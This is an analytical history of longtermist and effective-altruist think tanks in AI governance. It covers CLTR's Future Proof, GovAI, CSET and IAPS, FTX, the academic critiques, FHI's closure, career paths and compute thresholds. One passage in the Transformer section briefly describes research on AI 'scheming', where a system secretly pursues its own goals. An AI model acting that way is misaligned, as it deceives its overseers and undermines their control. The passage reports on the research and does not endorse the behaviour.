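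The proposals circulated in the same way. Ord described the main reform of risk management in an FHI working paper, *Proposal for a New 'Three Lines of Defence' Approach*. He, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer also signed a submission on the government's planned resilience strategy, *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, on behalf of FHI, CSER and CLTR. Two of the seven public figures who endorsed *Future Proof* also had ties to CSER. Martin Rees co-founded it, and Des Browne, a former defence secretary, was a visiting researcher there.

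*Future Proof* discloses these affiliations, including the seats on CLTR's board, and such overlaps are common in small fields. Sam Clarke estimated the following January that about 60 longtermists worked in AI governance, so it would have been hard to find eleven specialists with no connection to one another. But an official who received the submission should not have treated its three signatures as three independent assessments, because the signatories had worked together and at least two of them had helped to write the report on which much of the submission was based.

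### What *Future Proof* asked for

Ord and colleagues thought that Britain was fairly good at listing risks but poor at making anybody responsible for them. The most recent National Risk Register, for example, had suggested that a new infectious disease other than influenza might kill up to 100 people. They proposed a system in common use in industry, the "three lines of defence":

1. Units of two to six civil servants in the relevant departments would manage particular risks from day to day. A unit in the business and energy department might look after the electrical grid.
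2. A chief risk officer, at the head of a new government office, would assign risks to ministers, check their plans and hold them to account.
3. An independent institute, answerable to Parliament, would audit the whole system and look for dangers that no department owned.

They estimated that the structure would cost £8.3 million a year. They considered the objection that it could become isolated from the rest of government, and answered that the main problem was a lack of accountability, which coordination alone wouldn't solve. They also suggested a cheaper version, in which the National Audit Office would do the auditing, though without specialist knowledge of extreme risks.

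On AI, their proposals ranged from small changes in staffing to international commitments:

- The government should develop its own capacity to track progress in AI, at £600,000 a year.
- Technical experts should work in Parliament and the civil service under a scheme modelled on TechCongress, an American fellowship. This would cost £1.5 million a year.
- Britain should keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, and persuade other countries to do the same.
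- Officials should test computer and AI systems for weaknesses throughout their working lives, at £200,000 a year.
- The Ministry of Defence should change its definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Under the existing definition a weapon had to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which no system under development could do.
- Researchers who worked on AI safety or socially useful applications should receive free computing power, at £35 million a year.

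The report's costed proposals, including those on biological threats, total £53.4 million a year plus a one-off prize of £3 million. Computing power accounts for about two-thirds of the annual sum. Ord and his co-authors compared costs of this kind with the more than £300 billion that Covid-19 had cost the country in 2020. The comparison makes the package look very cheap, but it leaves out how much the package would reduce the chance of another such disaster.

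The AI chapter mentions a common AI safety concern, machines that do not share human objectives, but also unemployment, concentrated power and patterns of discrimination that AI could entrench. Its case for better testing would make sense even to officials who were not concerned about human extinction.

Longtermist ethics is easiest to see in a proposal to change how the Treasury values the future. When the Treasury compares policies, it reduces future costs and benefits by 3.5 per cent for each year of delay. At that rate, a benefit of £1,000 in thirty years counts as about £356 today. Part of the reduction simply reflects a preference for having good things sooner. Ord and colleagues wanted the government to set that part to zero and lower the overall rate, so that policies would not unfairly favour people alive today. The claim that a harm matters no less because it comes later is the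 first step in the argument for longtermism. But an economist could accept that claim without the other steps, and the change would have affected ordinary decisions about flood defences as much as decisions about AI.

### What the government adopted

The British government adopted some of what CLTR wanted, but it is hard to say how much of this was due to the report, because several measures were under way before June 2021. That March, in a review of security and foreign policy, the government had promised a national resilience strategy and an external review of how it assessed risks. It had also announced a review of its biosecurity strategy. *Future Proof* welcomed these plans and tried to influence their content.

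The government had also just declined a parliamentary committee's proposal for a national centre for biosecurity. Ord and his co-authors still thought such a centre would be ideal, but said the new UK Health Security Agency could do the job instead if it prepared for deliberate attacks and laboratory accidents as well as natural pandemics.

In December 2021 a House of Lords committee published its own report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*. According to Airmic, an association of risk managers, the government accepted many of the committee's recommendations and agreed to consider others. This is evidence that Parliament was considering the subject, but not that ministers adopted CLTR's list. Progress was also slow. In summer 2022 the Institute for Government, a London think tank, noted that a promised update on the resilience strategy had not appeared.

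The closest match on AI came in 2023, when Britain founded its AI Safety Institute. *Future Proof* had called for people inside government who could follow the progress of AI, and the new institute did this on a far larger scale. By then ChatGPT had changed the politics of the subject. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) says policymakers around the world woke up to AI "quite abruptly". CLTR and its co-authors may have made it easier for officials to know what to do, but the timing suggests that officials acted more because of the technology itself.

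### A new institute inside an old one

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) grew out of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that the effective altruists Peter Wildeford and Marcus Davis founded in 2018. Rethink Priorities studied several of effective altruism's causes, including animal welfare, and built an AI governance team. In 2023 it launched IAPS as a separate institute for this work.

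Governments had begun to draft rules for advanced AI, and many lacked experts, so the timing suited a think tank that could answer questions quickly. Rethink Priorities' *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* described the new body's mission as reducing risks from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The institute would produce long studies based on its own research agendas and short briefings for decision-makers who needed an answer soon. It also aimed to bring more people into the field and help those already in it coordinate.

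IAPS has its own name, website and research programme, but was not a separate charity as of April 2026. According to IAPS's *Governance*, Rethink Priorities is its fiscal sponsor and handles its operations, and IAPS answers to the Rethink Priorities board. GovAI had the same kind of arrangement with Effective Ventures for three years before leaving. An official who reads an IAPS briefing might not realise that an effective altruist organisation is legally responsible for IAPS, though the IAPS website discloses this.

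Sponsorship lets a young institute start work without first hiring people to run payroll, draw up contracts and file accounts, but the sponsor's board has final authority. If the sponsor runs into trouble or changes its plans, the institute may have to move, even if its own work is going well.

IAPS is funded by non-profit foundations and individuals. It does not accept money from for-profit organisations, or any money it believes might compromise its intellectual independence. This policy prevents an AI company from paying directly for research on how to regulate it, but allows gifts from a person whose wealth depends on AI shares, unless IAPS decides that a particular gift would compromise its independence. GovAI's ban on corporate donations has the same limit. Neither policy reduces dependence on a few philanthropic funders, which is the more common complaint about institutes of this kind.

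### Washington's different recruits

CSET started in 2019 with money from Open Philanthropy, but it recruited a very different staff. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, and had earlier worked at FHI. Toner, who helped found CSET, came from Open Philanthropy. Both therefore had links to the network that produced GovAI.

CSET is part of Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), Toner, who became interim executive director in September 2025, calls it the first Washington think tank to focus entirely on security and emerging technology. She writes that from the beginning it looked for people with data skills, foreign languages, national security experience and technical expertise. Few of them came to AI out of concern for the distant future.

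Much of the centre's work would fit into any security think tank and doesn't require a view on whether AI might destroy humanity. In 2025 its researchers examined nearly 3,000 Chinese defence contracts related to AI to find out how commercial companies work with China's armed forces. Others studied the supply of cybersecurity workers or told Congress how China acquires American technology.

Other projects are closer to the concerns of the AI safety camp. That summer the centre held a closed workshop on the automation of AI research, in which AI systems would do more of the work of building their successors. It also published an early and influential paper on the importance of AI chips. China specialists might read the paper to learn how export controls could slow a rival army, while longtermists might read it for compute governance, which means monitoring or regulating AI through the computing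 power it needs.

Luke Muehlhauser's policy at Open Philanthropy was to choose projects for their long-term value, whether or not the researchers were longtermists. CSET is a large example of this policy. Open Philanthropy could influence which problems received attention, while CSET's staff followed the methods and interests of their own professions.

Critics can still object that money and senior appointments matter more than the views of junior analysts. A founding director decides whom to hire, and a large grant lets a new centre grow much faster than its competitors. This is a good argument against calling CSET wholly separate from the longtermist network, but a weaker one for placing its researchers in the AI safety camp, because most would fail the tests of belief and subject.

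### Lawyers and diplomats

Two smaller institutes took longtermist ideas to professions that had shown little interest in them. The legal scholar Christoph Winter and several colleagues founded the Legal Priorities Project in 2020 to identify the legal questions that mattered most for the long-term future, much as effective altruists tried to identify the most important causes.

Winter and nine co-authors published a research agenda in January 2021. GovAI listed it among the works its own people had contributed to. Two of the co-authors, Cullen O'Keefe and Jonas Schuett, were GovAI affiliates, and O'Keefe had led the work on the Windfall Clause. The Legal Priorities Project later concentrated on AI and became the Institute for Law and AI. The new name made its subject clearer to lawyers who had never heard of "legal priorities", and dropped a phrase that came from effective altruism's way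 of ranking problems.

Konrad Seifert and Maxime Stauffer, who had been active in effective altruism in Switzerland, founded the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance in Geneva in 2021. They chose Geneva because it hosts many United Nations bodies and diplomatic missions, which they wanted to give more weight to future generations. Unlike the founders of IAPS, they included the long term in their institute's name. Diplomats already used the phrase "future generations", so the subject was more familiar to them than it might have been to ministers focused on the next election.

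### Founders, funders and staff

These institutes are easier to compare if one asks what longtermists contributed to each of them:

| Relationship | What longtermists contributed | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Founded by longtermists | The original purpose, the first leaders and usually the early money | GovAI, IAPS, the Legal Priorities Project, the Simon Institute |
| Funded by longtermists, but with mostly other staff | Money, and some influence over leaders and subjects | CSET |
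| Staffed in part by longtermists | Their own work and advice | DeepMind |

CLTR probably belongs with the institutes founded by longtermists. The evidence is less direct than for the others, because Mercer and Dannreuther came from the civil service and presented their proposals mainly as a way to improve national resilience. But they worked closely with CSER from early on, put people from FHI and OpenAI on their board, and made future generations part of their case to the Treasury.

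The categories describe an institute's ties to longtermists, which can weaken at different speeds. If Open Philanthropy had stopped funding CSET, the centre could have continued to study Chinese technology with another donor's money. IAPS would find it harder to cut its ties to effective altruism, because its sponsor's board would still govern it even if all its money came from a foundation with no interest in the movement. At DeepMind, longtermist staff's influence depends on whether the company listens to them and how long they stay.

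An institute's founders are a poor guide to what it is like now. GovAI has more than tripled in size since Dafoe led it at Oxford, and he has left both the management and the board. Its new employees could have joined because they feared human extinction, wanted to work on public policy, or wanted a good job in London.

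## The FTX collapse, the academic critics and the end of FHI, 2021 to 2024

Between 2021 and 2024, an association with effective altruism became a disadvantage for AI governance researchers. Two scholars of existential risk criticized the philosophy behind the field, one of the field's richest donors turned out to be a fraudster, and social scientists began to study its members as a closed community. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), where much of the work had begun, shut down in April 2024.

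### Criticism from inside the field

Carla Zoe Cremer worked at FHI and Luke Kemp at its sister institute in Cambridge, so they were criticising their own colleagues. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, supported the study of human extinction but thought that a "techno-utopian approach" had dominated it from the start. Their argument runs as follows:

1. One set of values shaped the field. Its best-known texts combine strong longtermism with transhumanism, which favours enhancing people into something beyond human, and total utilitarianism, which seeks the largest possible sum of well-being. Bostrom's two main papers on existential risk had 1,046 citations between them, while one of the few rival frameworks had 24.
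2. Few people hold these values. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, and total utilitarians are only a fraction of that group.
3. The usual definitions of existential risk conceal the values. If humanity's "potential" requires advanced technology, then a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress counts as an existential catastrophe.
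4. The values distort the advice. Researchers who think humanity must reach technological maturity will try to make a dangerous technology safer when they could try to stop it, and may accept extreme measures to protect an enormous future.
5. Everybody has to live with the results of such advice. Researchers should therefore separate the science of extinction from the ethics of the far future, recruit people with different values, and put their proposals to assemblies of ordinary citizens.

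Cremer and Kemp's main example of extreme measures is a 2019 paper in which Bostrom imagined a world where new technology lets small groups destroy civilisation. He sketched a system in which everybody would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and officials could send police or drones to stop a suspect. Cremer and Kemp feared that an aspiring autocrat could use the idea. They pointed out that American presidents had already gained sole power to launch nuclear weapons because of the threat of sudden nuclear war. They also cited a study of natural disasters in which governments that used more emergency powers had more deaths, even after allowing for the size of the disaster.

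Cremer and Kemp also criticised *Future Proof*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's report to the British government. Like Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, it recommended research to make advanced AI safe, and they asked why neither proposed a moratorium or a survey of what citizens wanted. Scholars of existential risk seemed more willing to stop dangerous research in biology. Cremer and Kemp suspected that this was because AI, unlike experiments on viruses, is central to the techno-utopian future.

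Cremer and Kemp call the techno-utopian approach an "ideal type" and accept that not every publication that draws on it supports every element. This makes their criticism hard to apply to any particular researcher. Shulman and Thornley's later cost-benefit case for preventing catastrophes, for example, doesn't require any view about posthumans. It does rely on Ord's probability estimates, though, and Cremer and Kemp thought that such numbers made personal judgement look more scientific than it was.

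They also concede that an unpopular moral view may be correct, but argue that relying on a view few people share is risky because nobody knows which moral theory is right. They answer the objection that scholars are free to explore odd ideas by saying that these scholars were seeking power. Boris Johnson had quoted Ord while prime minister, and a report by the UN secretary-general had mentioned existential risk. But they agree that almost everyone would want to avoid extinction, so their complaint is a stronger objection to plans to settle the galaxy than to a law meant to stop an AI system from killing people.

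Ord's answer to the problem of hidden values was that humanity should first make itself safe and only then hold a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp objected that nobody can identify the threats to humanity's potential without first deciding what that potential is.

Their remedy is harder to assess. They cite work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who modelled groups of problem-solvers and found that a diverse group can outperform a more uniform group of individually better members. They also note that democracies prevent famines. A longtermist could object that future people can't attend an assembly, and that voters who must pay for precautions now may neglect them. Still, a governance institute could consult the public without changing its philosophy. Zhang and Dafoe's survey of Americans had been a small step in that direction, although a survey doesn't let people reject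 a proposal.

### FTX and its money

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was an effective altruist and for a time a billionaire. In February 2022 FTX's foundation launched the Future Fund, which planned to give at least $100 million that year to projects meant to improve the long-term future. AI was one of its main subjects. The fund supported organisations, individual researchers and journalism, and offered prizes.

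Some of the recipients had little to do with the movement. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Shazeda Ahmed, a social scientist who studied AI safety researchers, told Hendrix (2024) that some computer science professors had used their grants to buy a semester free of teaching. She said they saw the money as an ordinary grant and did not look into the ideas behind it. Sorting researchers by funder would have put these professors in the AI safety camp.

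FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. The Future Fund's staff resigned as the exchange collapsed, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. People waiting for grants had to find other money or give up their projects, while those who had already received grants faced the risk that the bankrupt company might claim the money back for its creditors.

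Effective Ventures, GovAI's fiscal sponsor at the time, later agreed to pay the bankrupt company about $26.8 million, as much as its British and American charities had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Although GovAI may not have spent any of this money, it was legally part of a charity that had to return it. Few people would have considered this risk of fiscal sponsorship when GovAI left Oxford.

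AI governance still had another large funder, Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp counted $196 million that it had awarded by December 2021 for work on potential risks from AI, though not all of this was for work on existential risk. Open Philanthropy kept making grants to GovAI after the collapse. The field lost some money and a second large funder, and came to depend even more on Open Philanthropy.

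### What happened to the label

The damage to effective altruism's reputation is harder to measure. William MacAskill, who had advised the Future Fund, wrote publicly within days that he was ashamed if goodwill towards the movement's ideas had helped to launder a fraud. His definition of effective altruism forbids stealing for a good cause, so he could say that Bankman-Fried had broken its rules. A critic could answer that a movement that praises people for making money to give away has to expect some of them to make it dishonestly.

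Brennan later wrote in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that members of the movement had universally condemned the fraud, and that every large movement includes some people who do evil. The claim of universal condemnation is impossible to check, and it doesn't show how officials or journalists then viewed policy papers that mentioned effective altruism.

Published documents record some changes in wording. In 2021 GovAI wrote of supporting "the longtermist AI governance community". When the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy launched in 2023, it described its mission as reducing risks from frontier AI. The Legal Priorities Project, whose name had echoed effective altruism's way of ranking problems, became the Institute for Law and AI. These changes are consistent with a retreat from the label after FTX, but they are equally consistent with the effects of ChatGPT, since thousands of officials who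 had never heard of longtermism had become interested in AI.

Ahmed's recollections are weaker evidence. In May 2024 she told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had seen people on web forums advise each other not to mention a project's connection to effective altruism, or to play it down. She gave no dates, so it isn't clear whether FTX was the reason. She also remembered people in effective altruist clothing telling her that they liked the community but didn't agree with all of its ideas. She had met such people before her study, so some of this disagreement predated the scandal.

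Brennan sees nothing sinister in such discretion, since all social movements try to avoid needless controversy. That defence is fairer for a campaigner than for a researcher who advises a government. Ahmed recalled a philosopher asking whether the community disclosed its links, as scientists funded by tobacco companies do, and she thought it tended to do the opposite. An official who learns of a link only from a hostile newspaper will probably trust the advice less than one who knew from the start.

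### An ethnography of AI safety

Ahmed began her study in 2022 because she expected Bankman-Fried's money to give a small, tightly connected community much more influence. She and four colleagues from Princeton published *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* in 2024. They describe this community as an "epistemic community", a group whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge. They wanted to know how it sustains itself.

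*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a proposed code of conduct for safety researchers, describes the study as an ethnography based on observing forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. The abstract, which Princeton CITP (the university's Center for Information Technology Policy) printed to announce a talk, names four sites:

| Site | How it can sustain the community |
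|---|---|
| Career advice and web forums | Newcomers find jobs, colleagues and a shared vocabulary |
| AI forecasting | People turn beliefs about future AI into dates and probabilities that others can cite |
| Research papers | Researchers turn the community's concerns into technical problems |
| Prize competitions | Funders attract people to the problems they consider important |

Ahmed and her colleagues illustrate the process with an imaginary computer science student who wants to do good. She joins a student society, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows debates on the forums. Persuaded that AI is the great problem of her time, she takes a job at a technology company and helps to build language models. In the evenings she reads papers on the same forums about making them safer. She notices only later that the community that shaped her career is also shaping what journalists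 and politicians think about AI.

The study's main finding is that community-building and research reinforce each other, because the forums bring in people who write papers and the papers give the forums more to discuss. According to the proposed code of conduct, Ahmed and her colleagues found that close networks and shared jargon gave a fairly small group great influence over policy, that its members relied heavily on trust and reputation, and that they risked becoming an intellectual monoculture. The group is still heard in public debate because its members have spread through companies, universities and policy organisations. In 2022 Ahmed asked her co-authors why the study would matter if the community dissolved within a year, but by 2024 the community was larger than ever.

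The study provides limited evidence about governance researchers. Technical researchers and keen amateurs are easy to observe at its four sites, but people who spend their week briefing civil servants may never post on a forum. The study also covers one community in depth and deliberately leaves out the AI ethics camp. Without a comparison, it is hard to tell how unusual the AI safety community is, because specialists in a small academic field often know each other, share jargon and trust people by reputation.

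AI governance researchers also reached different conclusions, and in 2021 Luke Muehlhauser had failed to find agreement among them on policy goals. But most of them shared the premise that advanced AI could be catastrophic. If Ahmed and her colleagues are right, the danger lies in shared premises like this one, because people who disagree about everything else may never check them.

Frazier (2024), a law professor who directs the Center for Law and AI Risk, took nearly the opposite view in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*. He wrote that the community drew on many countries and professions, and that this protected it from being dismissed as insular. But he defined membership by shared concern, and his examples of its diversity include people who had raised similar doubts about AI without joining. A community defined this loosely is bound to look diverse, whereas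 Ahmed and her colleagues studied a much smaller circle.

### The TESCREAL argument

The study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* that also contained a more sweeping attack. Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who founded the research institute DAIR, wrote it with Émile Torres, a philosopher who now criticises the movement after spending ten years in it. Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists want posthuman minds to spread through space. Singularitarians expect superhuman machines fairly soon, and rationalists try to improve how people reason.

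Torres told Hendrix that the profit motive explains why Google and Microsoft put billions into AI, but not why anybody founded DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. Torres said the founders got that aim from the TESCREAL movement, whose members thought superintelligence would bring either utopia or extinction. On this account, the field of AI safety came from the same movement, so the people who warn about AGI helped start the race to build it.

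According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind AGI come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres say that the racism, ableism and other attitudes of the old eugenicists remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that its members use the language of "safety" to evade accountability for systems that harm marginalised people.

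Shared ancestry doesn't settle whether a claim is true. Even if Gebru and Torres are right about all of the history, an advanced AI system might still escape its makers' control. A suspect origin is a reason to examine an idea more closely, especially if its supporters have stopped examining it, but that examination has to look at the evidence for the danger.

Brennan makes the related objection that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held the rest. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Gebru and Torres's label also covers people who want opposite policies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist community, wants an indefinite pause in AI research, whereas the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths. Brennan grants that the two share assumptions that outsiders would find strange, much as Republicans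 and Democrats share a belief in elections. One can infer those assumptions from the label, but not which AI laws somebody supports. Yudkowsky's position is also a counterexample to Cremer and Kemp's suspicion that people with this outlook will not consider stopping AI.

Brennan argues that the real disagreement is about facts. On this view, anybody who thinks AI might kill everyone within 30 years will worry about it, and anybody who doesn't will worry more about climate change. "The philosophy doesn't really enter into it," Brennan writes. This goes too far, because Brennan's own example shows that people who agree on the facts can reach different conclusions if their philosophies differ. Ord put the chance that climate change causes human extinction at one in a thousand. Brennan says that a person who accepts this figure should give climate change somewhat more priority, but that a longtermist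 who accepts it should seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes.

Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on history and matters more for governance. Engineers can test a system built for a particular task, such as diagnosing a disease, because they know what it should do. But Gebru and Torres write in their abstract, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, that nobody can properly test an undefined system such as AGI. If they are right, developers could not comply with a law that required them to prove such a system safe. Many people in the AI safety camp would accept much of this and conclude that governments should restrict the most general systems. Torres and Yudkowsky would disagree about most things, but both support a moratorium on AI research.

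The special issue was also somewhat insular. Its editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix they had collected papers about power in AI that were struggling to find a publisher. Earlier reviewers had found some of them too negative or too quick to generalise about people. Metcalf thought these reviewers were protecting their own community from criticism, and the editors arranged a "supportive" process in which the contributors reviewed each other's work. The earlier reviewers may well have been unfair, but readers have less reason to trust an account of a closed intellectual community when the authors' allies have reviewed it.

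### A warning from a friendlier source

Some later criticism came from Transformer, a publication with close ties to the field. Its main funder was Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy was by then called. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, which discloses this funding, describes how safety researchers left universities for companies and non-profits and built what amounts to a separate system of training, funding and publication.

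Speed was a large part of the reason. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years in other fields. Many researchers therefore publish on the forum LessWrong or as preprints. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, had asked non-academic safety researchers why they avoided the usual venues. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and were too busy.

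The Transformer essay argues that friends end up judging each other's work, because funders, researchers and company employees in London and around San Francisco often share offices and social circles, and sometimes homes. It quotes a warning that research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, could repeat the mistakes of the scientists who thought they had taught apes language. Those scientists wanted a particular result and read too much into what they saw. By avoiding slow outside review, safety researchers also gave up some of the public trust it earns.

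Most of the essay is about technical research, but governance researchers have fewer ways to discover that their friends are wrong. Think tanks of every kind publish reports without academic peer review, and officials can ignore proposals they dislike. Governance researchers also can't rerun a country's AI policy with a different law, the way technical researchers can repeat an experiment on a language model to check its result.

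### FHI closes

FHI's troubles at Oxford began before most of these events. In 2018 Open Philanthropy awarded it £13.3 million, which was linked at the time to the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy. Sandberg writes that much of the money remained unspent because the faculty had too few administrators to handle the hiring and later stopped it altogether. The institute peaked at around 40 staff shortly before the pandemic.

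In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. The faculty froze FHI's fundraising and hiring from 2020, decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and closed the institute on 16 April 2024. Sandberg describes a slow suffocation by bureaucracy. Getting one small grant into FHI's account, after the funder and the university had both approved it, took reading and writing 308 emails. One administrator made that amount of work a unit of effort called "the Oxford".

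Oxford said much less in public. *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, a post on LessWrong, quotes a university statement that called the decision difficult and praised the institute's contribution. The post calls this a "non-statement". Without the faculty's account, we can't tell whether it objected to FHI's subject, its management or its habit of ignoring procedures. FHI's own people accepted part of the blame. The final report, in a passage the post also quotes, compares FHI to a colourful fish that grew too big for its hole in the reef and upset the neighbours.

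The freeze began before *Democratising Risk* and the collapse of FTX, so neither can have caused it. They may have made FHI harder to defend in 2023, but neither FHI's statement nor Sandberg's account of its final years gives them as a reason.

The closure had little direct effect on AI governance, because the governance team, by then FHI's largest, had left in 2021. GovAI had attributed its departure mainly to Allan Dafoe's move to DeepMind, while Sandberg says the team left to escape the faculty's restrictions. The two explanations are compatible. The timing was fortunate, because the freeze drove away FHI's lead researchers and many of its junior ones, while GovAI could hire freely.

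## Into governments, AI companies and mainstream think tanks, 2020 to 2026

Allan Dafoe moved to DeepMind in 2021. Such departures counted as successes under his model of field-building. Over the next five years, many people left GovAI and similar institutes for governments, AI companies and think tanks with no roots in effective altruism. A new employer can change what people study, what they are allowed to publish and what they call their work, even if their beliefs stay the same.

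### Five careers

At DeepMind, Dafoe led the "Long-term Strategy and Governance Team", according to his Cambridge profile, CSER's *Allan Dafoe*. By August 2026 he was Director of Frontier Safety and Governance, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe*. His title no longer included "long-term", the longtermists' own word, but now included "safety". So people who join companies don't always drop the safety label, though a job title may reflect a reorganisation more than anyone's convictions.

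Jade Leung helped to found GovAI and was its head of research and partnerships, according to GovAI's *Jade Leung*. She then went to OpenAI and became governance lead there in June 2022. According to BusinessCloud, she joined Britain's AI Safety Institute as chief technology officer in October 2023, when the government was still setting it up. In August 2025 she also became the prime minister's adviser on AI.

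Leung left both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would instead take two advisory roles, as vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. She was also due to start a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a conservative-leaning research centre at Stanford. She had joined the government under a Conservative prime minister and continued to advise it under two Labour prime ministers.

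Markus Anderljung was a consultant at EY in Sweden and then GovAI's deputy director before a secondment to the Cabinet Office. He then returned to GovAI, where he was Director of Policy and Research as of August 2025. From 2024 he was also a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act. He worked on the part about models that pose "systemic risk". There were thirteen chairs and vice-chairs, and around a thousand people and organisations took part in the consultation, so it would be wrong to credit him with any particular clause.

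Lennart Heim, a computer engineer, was a senior research fellow at GovAI before he moved to RAND, a large American research organisation that does much of its work for the federal government. He was there from January 2024 to December 2025, according to RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro*, and led a team that studied the computing power behind advanced AI. He brought the community's habit of forecasting to RAND and assigned his students at its graduate school the "Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters". He now works independently in Washington and still advises governments and AI companies.

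Jess Whittlestone made the shortest move of the five, getting closer to officials but staying in the same network. She worked at Cambridge when she argued against dividing AI research into near-term and long-term camps, and when she contributed to *Future Proof*. By August 2025, according to GovAI's *Team*, she was head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR).

All five still had ties to GovAI in August 2025. Anderljung worked there, Dafoe, Leung and Whittlestone were affiliates, and Heim was an adjunct fellow. Four of GovAI's 22 affiliates worked at DeepMind, and one was the secretary general of the Finnish president's office. An affiliation may involve little work, but it makes former colleagues easy to reach.

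### Where the fellows went

Five prominent people may not be typical. GovAI also names some of the employers its fellows went to:

| Year of fellowship | Governments and legislatures | Think tanks and non-profits | Companies and industry bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology; EU AI Office; US Department of Commerce | RAND; Future of Life Institute; French Center for AI Safety | Google DeepMind; Frontier Model Forum |
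| 2025 | UK AI Security Institute; US Senate | Foundation for American Innovation; Institute for Law and AI; SafeAI Forum | Google DeepMind; Anthropic; Frontier Model Forum |

GovAI chose these names to show that its graduates hold influential jobs. It doesn't say how many work for each employer, so the list doesn't show whether more fellows went to the Senate or to DeepMind. A year after the fellowship, 60 per cent of fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance. The share who stay close to the subject is somewhat higher, because GovAI counts technical AI safety as a different field. GovAI has now built a database of its alumni's careers and could use it to publish the number at each employer.

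An independent researcher took a wider view and went through the profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes, including GovAI, MATS and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The results mostly concern how often people go from one fellowship to another:

| Programme | Fellows | Did another fellowship | Before this one | After this one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | 118 | 24 | 15 | 12 |
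| IAPS | 12 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| All nine | 647 | 139 | 80 | 72 |

Four-fifths of GovAI's fellows had done no other fellowship, so the programme was not mainly drawing on a small group of people who moved between fellowships. The dataset includes only twelve IAPS fellows, too few to support a percentage. It lists only four of them as having done any other programme, yet it counts nine links between GovAI and IAPS fellowships. The sample probably misses some IAPS fellows, or the two counts use different rules.

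The researcher also quickly estimated that about 30 of the fellows, or 4.5 per cent, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. The share still in AI safety seemed about as high as the share MATS reports for its own alumni. These estimates are rough because AI tools extracted some of the data and the researcher had no formal definition for judging whether a job counted as AI safety.

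The published figures don't show which companies hired the fellows or how many fellows now work on making AI more capable, both of which one reader asked about. Further analysis of the dataset could show this, as well as how many GovAI or IAPS fellows entered government, but not where they would have worked without the fellowship.

### Computing power as a legal threshold

Compute governance has probably gone further into law than any other idea this network developed. Heim and Anderljung helped write *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which GovAI calls the first major report on the benefits and limits of the approach. The report argues that computing power is easier to control than data or algorithms. Officials can detect it because large data centres are hard to hide. Suppliers can refuse to sell or rent chips, whereas nobody can take back an algorithm once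 it is public. Computing power is also easy to measure, and very few companies can make the most advanced chips.

A training-compute threshold is the simplest way to use this in a law. Developers who use more than a set number of arithmetic operations to train a model take on extra duties. The EU's AI Act set its threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used 10<sup>26</sup>, ten times as many.

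Anyone can estimate the figure for a model whose size and training data are public. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each parameter accounts for roughly six operations: two when the model makes a prediction, and four when the training software works out how to improve it. The total is therefore

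6 × (4.05 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.56 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

That is nearly four times the European threshold and 38 per cent of the American one. A model of the same size would cross the European threshold after training on about 4.1 trillion tokens and the American one after about 41 trillion.

The AI Act requires more of developers than Biden's order did. It presumes that a general-purpose model above its threshold poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, though it can try to show that the presumption is wrong. Biden's order only required companies to tell the government about their training plans, security and safety test results. The order set a lower threshold, 10<sup>23</sup>, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

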